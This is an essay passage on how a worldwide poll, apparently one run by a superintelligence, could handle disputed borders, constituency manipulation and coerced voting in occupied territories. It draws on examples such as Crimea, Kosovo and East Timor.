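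If constituencies voted as blocs, letting people choose their own constituency would invite manipulation. In the hypothetical vote on cooling the planet, just over 2 million of Arden's supporters could switch Corvia's bloc from no to yes by naming Corvia as their constituency, without any change to borders. To prevent this, officials would have to demand proof of a connection to Corvia, and they would soon face the same arguments that stopped the referendum in Western Sahara.

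A third remedy is to agree on a date and use whatever borders existed then. The trouble is that each date favours somebody:

- On 30 June 1960, Somaliland was an independent state. It had left the British Empire four days earlier and joined Somalia the next day.
- At the start of 1971, Taiwan's government still held China's seat at the UN.
- At the start of 2008, Kosovo had not yet declared independence.
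- At the start of 2014, Ukraine still controlled Crimea.

Anyone choosing among these dates would know who would gain from each. A future date would be worse, since it would give states a reason to seize territory before it arrived. A fairly recent past date has one advantage: nobody can win extra votes by conquering territory now. The designers could accept later changes that the people concerned had agreed to and reject those imposed by force. This would protect against new disputes but do little to settle old ones, and someone would have to decide whether an agreement had been made freely.

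### Who runs the poll

Once each person has one vote in a worldwide total, it no longer matters how many states there are, whether Taiwan is one of them, or who represents Myanmar at the United Nations. But whoever runs the poll can still decide whether people can answer honestly. In September 2022 Russia held "referendums" in the four Ukrainian regions it was about to annex, and armed men accompanied some of the officials who went door to door. The authorities reported that 99 per cent of voters in Donetsk had chosen to join Russia.

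A neutral body can sometimes do better. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975 and claimed it as a province, but agreed in 1999 to let the UN organise a vote on the territory's future. UN staff registered about 450,000 people, including some abroad, and 78.5 per cent rejected autonomy within Indonesia, which led to independence. The UN did not need to settle the territory's status before it registered voters. But Indonesia remained in charge of security, and after the result, militias backed by its army killed many hundreds of people and destroyed much of the territory.

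A question about the atmosphere would threaten an occupying government much less than a vote on independence, so people might face less danger for answering it. But the government might refuse to let outsiders run the poll, or see polling the territory separately as a first step towards losing it. Kosovo's electoral commission could invite Serbian observers, and people who distrusted the commission could vote another secure way. In occupied Ukraine, neither government could run a poll that the other would believe, and Russia would be unlikely to let the UN in.

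If no safe poll is possible, the superintelligence should report these people as missing instead of accepting Russia's figures or guessing how they would have voted. It could then check whether there are enough missing votes to change the result. If 3 million adults are missing and a proposal leads by 200 million votes, their absence is unfair to them but does not put the outcome in doubt. If the lead is only 2 million, the superintelligence does not yet know what humanity has chosen, and should wait if waiting is safe.
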